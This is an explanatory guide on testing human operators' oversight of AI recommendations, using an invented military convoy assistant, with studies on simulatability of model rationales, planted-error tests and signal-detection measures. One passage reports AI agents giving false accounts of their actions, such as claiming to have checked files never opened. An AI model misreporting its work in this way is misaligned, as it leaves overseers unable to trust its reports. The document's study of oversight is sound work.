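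The invented scores below are for 20 questions, of which the assistant got ten right and ten wrong. The fifth column shows what the same officers would score on the random sample.

| Officer | Right recommendations predicted | Wrong recommendations predicted | Score on the balanced set | Score on the random sample | System knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the roads but not the assistant | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 80% | 0 |
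| Guesses | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Captain | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 55% | 82% | 0.1 |
| Lieutenant | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 85% | 88% | 0.7 |

The lieutenant, who knows the assistant's blind spots, beats the captain by only 6 points on the random sample but by 30 on the balanced set. Twenty questions are still too few to rank officers whose scores are closer together than these two, because the 95 per cent interval around the lieutenant's 0.7 runs from about 0.4 to 1.

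The formula assumes that officers judge the roads equally well whether the assistant is right or wrong, but the cases it gets wrong may also be harder for people. Suppose officers pick the better road in 90 per cent of the cases the assistant gets right and in only 60 per cent of those it gets wrong. If they gave their own choices as their predictions, they would get an *R* of 0.9, a *W* of 0.4 and a system-knowledge score of 0.3, even if they had never seen the assistant.

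An evaluator can correct for this with the comparison group that works without AI. Those officers choose a road in each case, and the evaluator scores their choices as if they were predictions of what the assistant will recommend. If this group scores 0.3 and officers who have used the assistant score 0.7, the difference of 0.4 is a fairer estimate than 0.7 of what the second group knows about the assistant.

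With three or more options, guessing no longer gives a score of 0, so it is better to report *R* and *W* separately and compare each with the same group.

### Early experiments

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiment to combine most of these precautions. Students predicted the outputs of small neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples of a model's behaviour, predicted its output for new cases, studied the same examples with explanations and then repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the model's output for it, and predicted the output for an altered version of the case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The models were right in half the cases, and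 half of the alterations changed the output.

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses and tested five kinds of explanation. Only two improvements in accuracy were statistically significant. LIME, which estimates how strongly each part of the input pushed the model towards its output, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71 per cent. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10 points, from about 63 per cent.

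This is weak evidence even for the two that worked. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, of which about one would be significant by chance. They attribute all the improvement to the explanations, but students in the forward test also saw the examples a second time, and no group took both rounds without explanations. Some students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, which they could not consult while predicting.

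The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output. Their ratings did not predict whether they would get the altered case right. For film reviews, the 95 per cent interval for the effect on accuracy of raising a rating from 4 to 5 ran from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 5. A weak relationship is still possible, but it would help little in choosing between explanations.

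In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 online workers much more practice than the students had. The workers predicted whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake, and could then rewrite the review and watch the model's output change in real time. Each worker saw the output for about 225 different texts in a 90-minute session. They still predicted only 53 to 61 per cent of the classifications correctly, depending on the model and the explanation, and no explanation produced a significant improvement.

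People can tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones only about 60 per cent of the time, so these workers could not have raised their scores much by assuming the model would agree with their own judgement. Their scores therefore mostly reflect what they knew about the model, which was very little.

Arora and colleagues concluded that prediction is too hard a test, because people may learn a few patterns in a model's behaviour without knowing how they combine. Their workers did better at a different task, rewriting a review so that the model changed its classification. Without explanations, workers changed the more complex model's classification of 12 per cent of test reviews. Those who had studied highlighted reviews and lists of words typical of each classification changed it for 32 per cent, though they were no better at predicting.

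This task would suit the convoy assistant well. The evaluator asks the officer for the smallest change to the input that would make the assistant recommend the southern road, then runs the assistant with the officer's change. Adding three attacks on the northern road would switch the recommendation, but adding the convoy numbers would not.

### Rationales written by language models

The models in those experiments only chose between two labels, and separate software explained their choices. A language model can write its own rationale, and a reader may use it to predict the model's answers to other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such predictions are correct. Asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and gave the reason that people in a mostly Muslim country seldom eat pork. A reader would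 expect it to answer yes about pork belly too, but it answered no.

Chen and colleagues used a language model to generate new questions related to each explanation and kept those for which a reader could infer an answer from it. Call this set *C*, the reader's inferred answer to a question *h*(*x*) and the model's actual answer *o*(*x*). They defined two measures:

precision = number of questions in *C* where *h*(*x*) = *o*(*x*) ÷ number of questions in *C*

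generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in *C*

One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the pair. Suppose an officer reads the assistant's rationale for the northern road and then sees ten new pairs of roads. The officer can infer a recommendation for eight of them, and six of those eight match what the assistant actually recommends. Precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. If the eight cases are nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.9, generality is only 0.1.

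Precision excludes the two cases where the officer could infer nothing, so a rationale that applies to very few cases can still have high precision. Hase and Bansal avoided this by making people predict every case.

For yes-or-no factual questions, people made the predictions, and the precision of GPT-4's explanations was 81 to 84 per cent, which is unimpressive when a guess is right half the time. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision. Still, people must have been following the explanations, because precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent when the researchers made a model justify an answer it had not chosen. This check matters because the models answered about 76 per cent of the original questions correctly, so people might simply have been giving the true answers.

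Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would have predicted without an explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that baseline and reports the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieve:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If officers correctly predict 70 per cent of recommendations without rationales and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 per cent, which is the share of the officers' mistakes that the rationales removed. Across 18 language models on tasks such as diagnosing heart disease, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

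Language models, not people, made those predictions. When the explanations came from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain was only 2 to 4 points lower. Most of the benefit must therefore come from information about the task that any competent model could have supplied.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, misled every predictor and were worse than no explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

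Results for human predictors are less encouraging. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, with and without its explanations. Explanations raised accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct predictions in 700. This difference could easily be chance, though the paper counts it as a benefit. Confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. An armed force should worry if an explanation makes operators much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate.

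The kind of change made to the question affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, people predicted 82 per cent of answers correctly when the researchers changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36 per cent when the change contradicted an assumption in the question. Scores from two tests can therefore be compared only if the tests use comparable questions.

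The form of the explanation may also matter. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared rationales that models wrote themselves with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected the output. Three small language models answered questions about a passage of text, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. No people took part. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

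| Explanation | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential sentence or words, rewritten by a language model | 2 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1 to 1 |

A plain template that quoted the evidence was much more useful than a fluent sentence. Most convoy rationales probably resemble the third row, because an assistant usually gives its reasons after its recommendation.

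Step-by-step reasoning appears to improve predictions the most, but much of its advantage comes from help with the task. One model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18, so about three-quarters of the gain did not depend on which model had done the reasoning. A convoy rationale that reminded officers to check the bridge might likewise raise their prediction scores without teaching them anything specific to the assistant. To test this, an evaluator could give some officers a rationale from a different system that made the same recommendation.

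### Scoring plans and outputs that vary

A language-model assistant may recommend a whole movement plan instead of one of two roads, and no officer could predict its exact wording. Counting the words that the officer's prediction shares with the system's answer works for short answers such as names and dates, but "cross the bridge before midnight" and "do not cross the bridge before midnight" share nearly all their words and give opposite instructions.

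Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, score content instead of wording. They split an explanation into separate pieces of information and measure precision, the share of those pieces that appears in the model's output for a new case. People checked each piece, and precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. A language model split the explanations, and did so correctly for 96 per cent of the news explanations and 57 per cent of the medical ones. For military plans, a person should do the splitting, or at least check it.

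Their annotators compared explanations with outputs and did not write predictions of their own. To test officers, an evaluator could give them a form with a space for each decision in a plan, such as the road, departure time, escort and halts. Each officer fills it in before seeing the assistant's plan. If an officer fills in five of ten spaces and gets four right, the evaluator should report that 80 per cent of the predictions were correct and that they covered half the plan. Reporting only the first figure would favour officers who predicted only the obvious parts.

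Chen and colleagues suggest another option, in which people pick out the real output from among fakes. For the convoy, the evaluator could make the fakes by running the assistant on altered inputs, so that officers can't identify the real plan by its style. Each fake should differ from the real plan in something the officer ought to be able to predict.

The assistant's output can also change from run to run, so even an officer with perfect knowledge of it can't predict which way an evenly balanced case will go. In the invented reruns used to build the answer key, the assistant recommended the northern road in 12 of 20 runs when the southern road was listed first. An officer who predicts "northern" is right about the assistant's tendency but has a 40 per cent chance of being marked wrong if the evaluator compares the prediction with a single run. Across the six changes in that example, an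 officer who always predicted the more common recommendation would score only 83 per cent on average.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calculated this ceiling for two models. One of them, Qwen3-32B, had a normalised gain of 36 per cent, but no explanation could have achieved more than 78 per cent because the model's answers varied. A low score may therefore partly reflect the system's inconsistency, so an evaluator should report the ceiling next to the score.

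It is better still to ask how often the system tends to behave in a certain way. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a predictor judge whether editing a prompt would substantially change how often a model showed a given behavior. They ran each prompt 30 times before the edit and 30 times after. The correct answer was yes if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved by 15 or less, and they discarded cases in between. In one case, a model misread a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers replaced the names "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b".

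This rule would keep five of the six convoy changes. The answer would be yes for the longer distance, the weak bridge and the three attacks, and no for the rewording and the convoy numbers. The evaluator would leave out the order of the roads because it moved the rate by 40 points.

### Language models as stand-ins for operators

Much of the recent research uses language models instead of people to make the predictions, and a reader who misses this could easily mistake a result about models for one about operators. The table shows whether people or models made the predictions in each study.

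| Study | Whose outputs | Who predicted or checked them | Baseline without explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Small text and income classifiers | Students | Yes |
| Arora and colleagues | Detectors of fake reviews | Online workers | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Online workers for factual questions, GPT-4 for a second task | No |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | Language models writing summaries and medical suggestions | People, then GPT-4 Turbo on a larger set | No |
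| Hong and Roth, yes-or-no questions | Three language models | 28 people for GPT-4, language models for all three | Yes |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | 18 language models | Five language models | Yes |
| Hong and Roth, questions about a passage | Three small language models | Language models | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Two language models in the main tests | Language models | Yes |

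Language models are attractive stand-ins for operators because they cost less than twenty logistics officers and are always available. Chen and colleagues found some support for using them. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.49 and 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But their annotators had rules for deciding what follows logically from an explanation. Hong and Roth's volunteers guessed what the model would answer, and a language model matched their yes-or-no predictions only about 60 per cent of the time, when chance would give roughly 50. Explanations also raised the accuracy of Hong and Roth's language-model predictors by about 15 to 30 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the people.

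Poché and colleagues found two shortcuts that help to explain why stand-ins can mislead. They had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on sets where the classifier was wrong half the time. In one condition, the models saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. They still scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, so they must have correctly predicted at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors on those datasets.

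The predictors were probably solving the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations changed few of their predictions. In one set of biographies, an explanation that linked "dentist" to teeth and dental degrees received the same average score as one that linked it to professors and scholarship.

The second shortcut appeared when the researchers tried to block the first by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1". The best-scoring explanation was then one they had deliberately made useless, which only named the category. From it, the predictors could learn that Class_1 meant "surgeon", for example, and then solve the task as before. The explanation scored well because it revealed what the labels meant, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

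A stand-in for the convoy officer could also take the first shortcut, comparing attack counts and ignoring traffic. It would then predict the assistant's worst errors because it makes the same ones. The evaluator would conclude that the rationales prepare people for those errors, but the errors would surprise real officers, who know that a road without traffic has no attacks.

The predictors that Poché and colleagues tested had at most 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and did not reason step by step, so larger ones may make better use of explanations. That would not make them better substitutes for people, because a stronger model may be further from what a tired officer can do in three minutes. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 human participants and found that hints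 of bias and a lack of depth kept it from reproducing their behaviour accurately. They present this as a case study of the difficulties, not a verdict on the method.

Stand-ins are still useful for preparing a test. If several language models answer a question correctly without having seen anything about the assistant, the question may be testing knowledge of roads, and the evaluator should check it against the answers of the group that works without AI. If the models answer correctly only when they see the rationale, the evaluator should check whether the rationale gives the answer away. These trials are inexpensive and save officers' time, but evaluators still need predictions from officers to support any claim about what officers understand.

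### Judging tonight's road without predicting the next one

Prediction may seem the wrong thing to test, because the officer's job is to judge the recommendation on the screen. An officer who drove the northern road last month and knows about the armed group can reject the recommendation for a good reason without knowing what the assistant would choose elsewhere. Doctors similarly overrule colleagues whose next diagnosis they couldn't predict.

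Some evidence suggests that being able to predict a system does not guarantee that a person will notice when it is wrong. Arora and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others with models that estimated property prices. People could predict the output of a model that used two facts about a property, but not of one that used eight, and they failed to correct either model's mistakes. A system can also be too complicated to predict in full even when its individual recommendations are easy to check.

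But the officer who rejected the northern road relied on knowledge of that road. Next week the officer may have to choose between two roads they have never seen, with the assistant as the main source of information about both. The officer will then need to know which kinds of case the assistant gets wrong, and a prediction test can measure that knowledge. The test doesn't have to cover everything the assistant does. An officer should be able to predict that the assistant will favour a road because nobody has used it, but doesn't need to predict its choice between two equally safe roads.

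Karvonen and colleagues point out that predicting the effect of a change has no value in itself to someone who can make the change and run the model. The convoy officer could add the convoy numbers and ask again. But the officer would first have to suspect that traffic matters, and even then the assistant would recommend the northern road again. The lieutenant would recognise the blind spot, but the captain would think the recommendation had passed a check and approve it with more confidence than before.

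## Planting errors and counting how many are caught

An officer who knows that the assistant tends to recommend unused roads may still approve one at 2 a.m. while managing two other convoys. An evaluator can find out how often this happens by planting errors among sound recommendations and counting how many the officers catch.

### Making errors that resemble real ones

The best planted errors are mistakes the system has already made. If few have been logged, the reruns that produced the answer key will have exposed others, such as the assistant's repeated failure to account for traffic. Real mistakes are often duller than the ones an evaluator would invent. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics and found hallucinations (statements that a language model makes up) in 3.4 per cent of encounters.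 Most were wrongly expanded acronyms or drug names. A convoy assistant might similarly read "CP 4" in a patrol report as command post 4 when the patrol meant checkpoint 4.

The table gives four kinds of error for a convoy test. The third is easy to leave out because the recommendation is right.

| Planted error | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| False fact in the rationale | The rationale puts the bridge's limit at 60 tonnes. The engineers' sheet puts it at 40, and the heaviest truck weighs 45. | Reject |
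| Omitted report | The rationale leaves out yesterday's ambush on the recommended road. | Reject |
| Sound recommendation, bad reason | The assistant recommends the safer road because it is shorter. It is in fact longer. | Accept the road, object to the reason |
| Bad recommendation, plausible reason | The assistant recommends a road because it had no attacks. Nobody used it. | Reject |

If the evaluator records only approvals and rejections, an officer who never reads rationales will get a perfect score on the third case, where the recommendation is right but the reason given is wrong. That score therefore counts the case as a right recommendation, and the evaluator must separately count how many officers objected to the reason.

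*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may be especially hard to identify because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. The convoy officer can notice that the ambush report is missing only if it is available somewhere else. To plant an omission, the evaluator can delete the report from the assistant's input, leave it in the officer's file and save whatever the assistant then writes. The result will have the assistant's usual style, whereas a sentence the evaluator edited by hand might stand out.

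Assistants that carry out tasks themselves can also give a false account of what they did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) lists this among the failures that users report. For the convoy, the assistant might say it checked the truck weights when it never opened the file. Officers can catch this only if they can see a record of its actions.

A few experienced officers should look for each planted error beforehand, with as much time as they like. If none of them can find an error, nobody can fairly be expected to catch it, and if all of them find it at a glance, it will inflate the catch rate. This check won't remove all differences in difficulty, so the evaluator should report the catch rate for each error as well as the average.

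### Flagging, locating and explaining

An officer who objects to three recommendations in ten at random will, on average, reject 30 per cent of the wrong ones, which is the same catch rate as the twenty officers in the invented example. An officer who distrusts all computers would have an even higher catch rate.

The evaluator can tell these officers from ones who understand by asking where the error is and why it matters. If a rationale has six statements and the officer picks one at random, the chance of both objecting and picking the false one is 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5 per cent. A good explanation is even harder to produce by luck. "The road had no attacks because it had no traffic" shows that the officer found the flaw in a way that "I don't trust that road" does not. The evaluator can collect these answers in a comment box that appears with every recommendation, since a box that appeared only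 with the wrong ones would reveal which they were.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced the steps between checking something and catching the error. Thirty-six people each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that wrote code directly into their file. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which passed the check. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

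In one silent defect, code that kept a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects. In 65 of them, participants did some checking beyond the automatic check. In 40, they looked at something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They misread that evidence in five attempts, recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39 per cent of the 71 attempts.

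An evaluator who counted checks would have concluded that people oversaw the agent in 92 per cent of cases. For the convoy, a log might show that an officer opened the attack reports before approving the northern road, but only the officer's explanation can show whether they thought about traffic.

### Separating detection from suspicion

Explanations take time to score, and many evaluations record only approvals and rejections. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose analysing human oversight with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they object.

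The theory assumes that every recommendation arouses some suspicion in the officer. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. On a graph, the levels of suspicion form two overlapping bell curves, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones. The officer rejects a recommendation when suspicion passes a threshold.

Sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. If it is zero, the officer can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The criterion, *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. The officer leans towards accepting if *c* is positive and towards rejecting if it is negative.

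An evaluator can calculate both from two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that officers reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones that they reject:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z*, which any spreadsheet provides, converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, one of 0.84 becomes about 1, and one of 0.16 becomes about −1.

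In the invented example, officers reject 12 of 40 wrong recommendations (30 per cent) and 10 of 160 right ones (6.25 per cent). The two *z* values are −0.52 and −1.53, so *d*′ is about 1.0 and *c* is about 1.0. The peak for wrong recommendations is therefore about half a standard deviation above the midpoint, and the threshold is about one standard deviation above the midpoint. This means a typical wrong recommendation makes these officers somewhat suspicious, but not enough to reject it.

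The table compares them with three other invented groups.

| Group | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the example | 12 of 40 (30%) | 10 of 160 (6%) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| More suspicious officers | 28 of 40 (70%) | 50 of 160 (31%) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Better-informed officers | 28 of 40 (70%) | 10 of 160 (6%) | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Officers who reject at random | 12 of 40 (30%) | 48 of 160 (30%) | 0.0 | 0.5 |

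The more suspicious officers catch more than twice as many errors as those in the example, but only because they reject more recommendations, right or wrong. A lecture on automation bias could produce this change without teaching anyone how the assistant works. The better-informed officers catch just as many errors without the extra false alarms, which is what an evaluator would hope to see after training on the assistant's blind spots.

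That doesn't make the suspicious officers' threshold a bad one. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs:

best *c* = ln[(right recommendations ÷ wrong recommendations) × (cost of rejecting a right one ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)] ÷ *d*′

The test has four right recommendations for every wrong one. If accepting a wrong recommendation is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the bracket equals 1 and the best *c* is 0, which is the suspicious officers' threshold. The threshold of the officers in the example would be best if accepting a wrong recommendation were only about 1.4 times as bad. Few commanders would rate an ambush as only 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary detour, so these officers accept too readily for this test.

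The figures are only approximate. With 40 wrong and 160 right recommendations, the 95 per cent interval for a *d*′ of 1.0 runs from about 0.5 to 1.5, even if all the judgments are independent. The formulas also assume that the two curves are equally wide.

A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no *z* value. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a common correction that replaces 0 with 1/(2*N*) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of cases of that kind. The correction is harmless with 40 errors, but with two it can make an officer look more discerning than they are. An officer who approves all ten recommendations, two of them wrong, gets corrected rates of 0.25 for rejecting wrong recommendations and 0.0625 for rejecting correct ones. These give a *d*′ of about 0.9, even though the officer did not distinguish between the two kinds. When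 each officer sees so few errors, the evaluator should calculate *d*′ for the whole group rather than for each officer.

### How often people catch language models' errors

Programmers in recent experiments did little better than the convoy officers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements about what code should do, such as that a total is never negative. They accurately judged 74 per cent of correct assertions and 49 per cent of incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. If every judgment was a choice between correct and incorrect, these averages imply a *d*′ of about 0.6. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

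In the coding-agent study, participants fixed one silent defect 8 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent of the time, a difference that had not appeared in the pilot. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An armed force choosing people to review recommendations might therefore do better to look for logistics experience than enthusiasm about AI, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced.

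Participants seldom suspected that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 5.8 minutes when they missed a defect and 10.8 minutes when they fixed one. Some of the extra time must have gone into the fix, so the difference doesn't show how much longer an officer should spend on each recommendation.

Medicine has the closest parallel to a staff officer reading a rationale. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The group given suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers scored significantly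 lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free suggestions.

All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that the planted errors still affected physicians who had taken it. The model, GPT-4o, is long out of date, but that matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

Errors also get through in real clinics. In the Kenyan records, the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. The clinicians had other sources of information, including the patient. But in 118 encounters the tool fully removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first notes, so the paper argues for better safeguards rather than switching the tool off.

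*A large language model for complex cardiology care* is more encouraging. It reports that general cardiologists who oversaw a model called AMIE usually identified its hallucinations, and that they found clinically significant ones in 6.5 per cent of its responses. But that figure includes only the hallucinations the cardiologists noticed. An evaluator who plants errors knows how many there are, and so can also count the ones that are missed.

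The design of the display may also help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found an agent's errors faster when they reviewed the record of its actions in a redesigned interface. This speed is useful to an officer with three minutes, though it doesn't necessarily mean the officer will find more errors.

### Why operators will catch fewer errors in service

In the invented test, one recommendation in five is wrong. If only one in 50 is wrong in service, officers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors there, even if they understand the assistant equally well.

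The evidence comes mainly from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that started this research. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent of the images did.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one. This shift in their criterion was large, at 1.8 times the typical spread between people. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other objects, did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

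The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects, which suggests that journals may not have published weaker results. The pooled studies also compared rare targets with ones present about half the time, a larger difference in frequency than between one in five and one in 50.

Even a moderate shift would matter, though. If the officers understood the assistant as well as they did in the test, so that *d*′ stayed at 1.0, but *c* rose from 1.0 to 1.5, they would reject only 16 per cent of wrong recommendations instead of 30, and 2 per cent of right ones instead of 6.

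Errors of one kind can be rare even when errors in general are not. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a game where players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players found 27 per cent of these rare items and 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Officers who are used to the assistant ignoring traffic might similarly miss the one false bridge limit it gives in a year.

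Judging a rationale differs a lot from looking for a gun in a suitcase, and the effect of rarity can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include more items. With feedback, they became stricter, as in visual search. Convoy officers get a kind of feedback, since most convoys arrive safely after they approve a recommendation, including some that should have gone another way. The officers will therefore probably drift towards accepting recommendations.

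Inattention may explain many of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. If the same is true of officers, teaching them more about the assistant won't solve the problem.

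A second signature may not solve the problem either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgments reduced misses in almost every condition, but not where individuals missed more than half of the rare cases. The convoy officers miss 70 per cent. If three of them judge each recommendation independently and the majority decides, they will miss 78 per cent. If one objection is enough to stop the convoy, they will miss 34 per cent but also reject 18 per cent of sound recommendations. Officers who tend to miss the same errors would gain less from either rule.

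### The first failure

An operator who has never seen a system fail has little reason to expect a failure. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of error and trust the systems too much. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment that varied an automated system's reliability. People detected more of its failures when it failed more often, but even then they did worse than people who did the task by hand.

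*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

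Those averages cover all 12 errors, and people may respond differently to the first error than to later ones. The coding-agent study suggests that caution may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because the second figure comes from just six people.

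In a convoy test with an error every five cases, each error that officers notice may put them on guard for the next. To measure how they respond to a first failure, the evaluator can plant a single error after a long run of correct recommendations and report the result separately. Each officer can supply only one such observation, so a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 8 of 20 officers catch the error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 22 to 61 per cent.

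Testing only at the true error rate would take too many cases. A practical compromise is to measure *d*′ in the test with many errors, then run a smaller session with few errors to see how far the catch rate drops.

### Planting errors in live work

Airports avoid an artificial test by planting fictional threats in baggage screeners' daily work. In threat image projection, software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, a message explains that it was fictional. The system records the share of fictional threats that each screener detects. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who detect less than a minimum share must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

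*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied a European airport where screeners detected 88 per cent of fictional threats. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images for realism. They judged 34 per cent unrealistic, either because the threat was in an impossible position, such as through the heel of a shoe, or because no terrorist would have put it there. They judged 65 per cent of threats among loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8 per cent of threats inside bags.

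Unrealistic images are probably easier to detect, so 88 per cent likely overstates how many real threats these screeners would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for baggage screeners as high as 95 per cent. The two figures come from different tests, so realism can't account for the whole gap. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the scores are useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on fictional threats also do better on a certification test.

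Planting threats may also improve detection. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which security agents examined five sets of X-rays, with threats common only in the fourth. The agents detected more of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found a limit to this benefit. Students searched for a rare T or O among similar letters, and the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. When every extra target was a T, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials but no more of the Os. False alarms stayed below 1 per cent. By analogy, an organisation that planted only traffic errors might record a rising catch rate while officers missed as many wrong bridge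 limits as before.

Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms as well as detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

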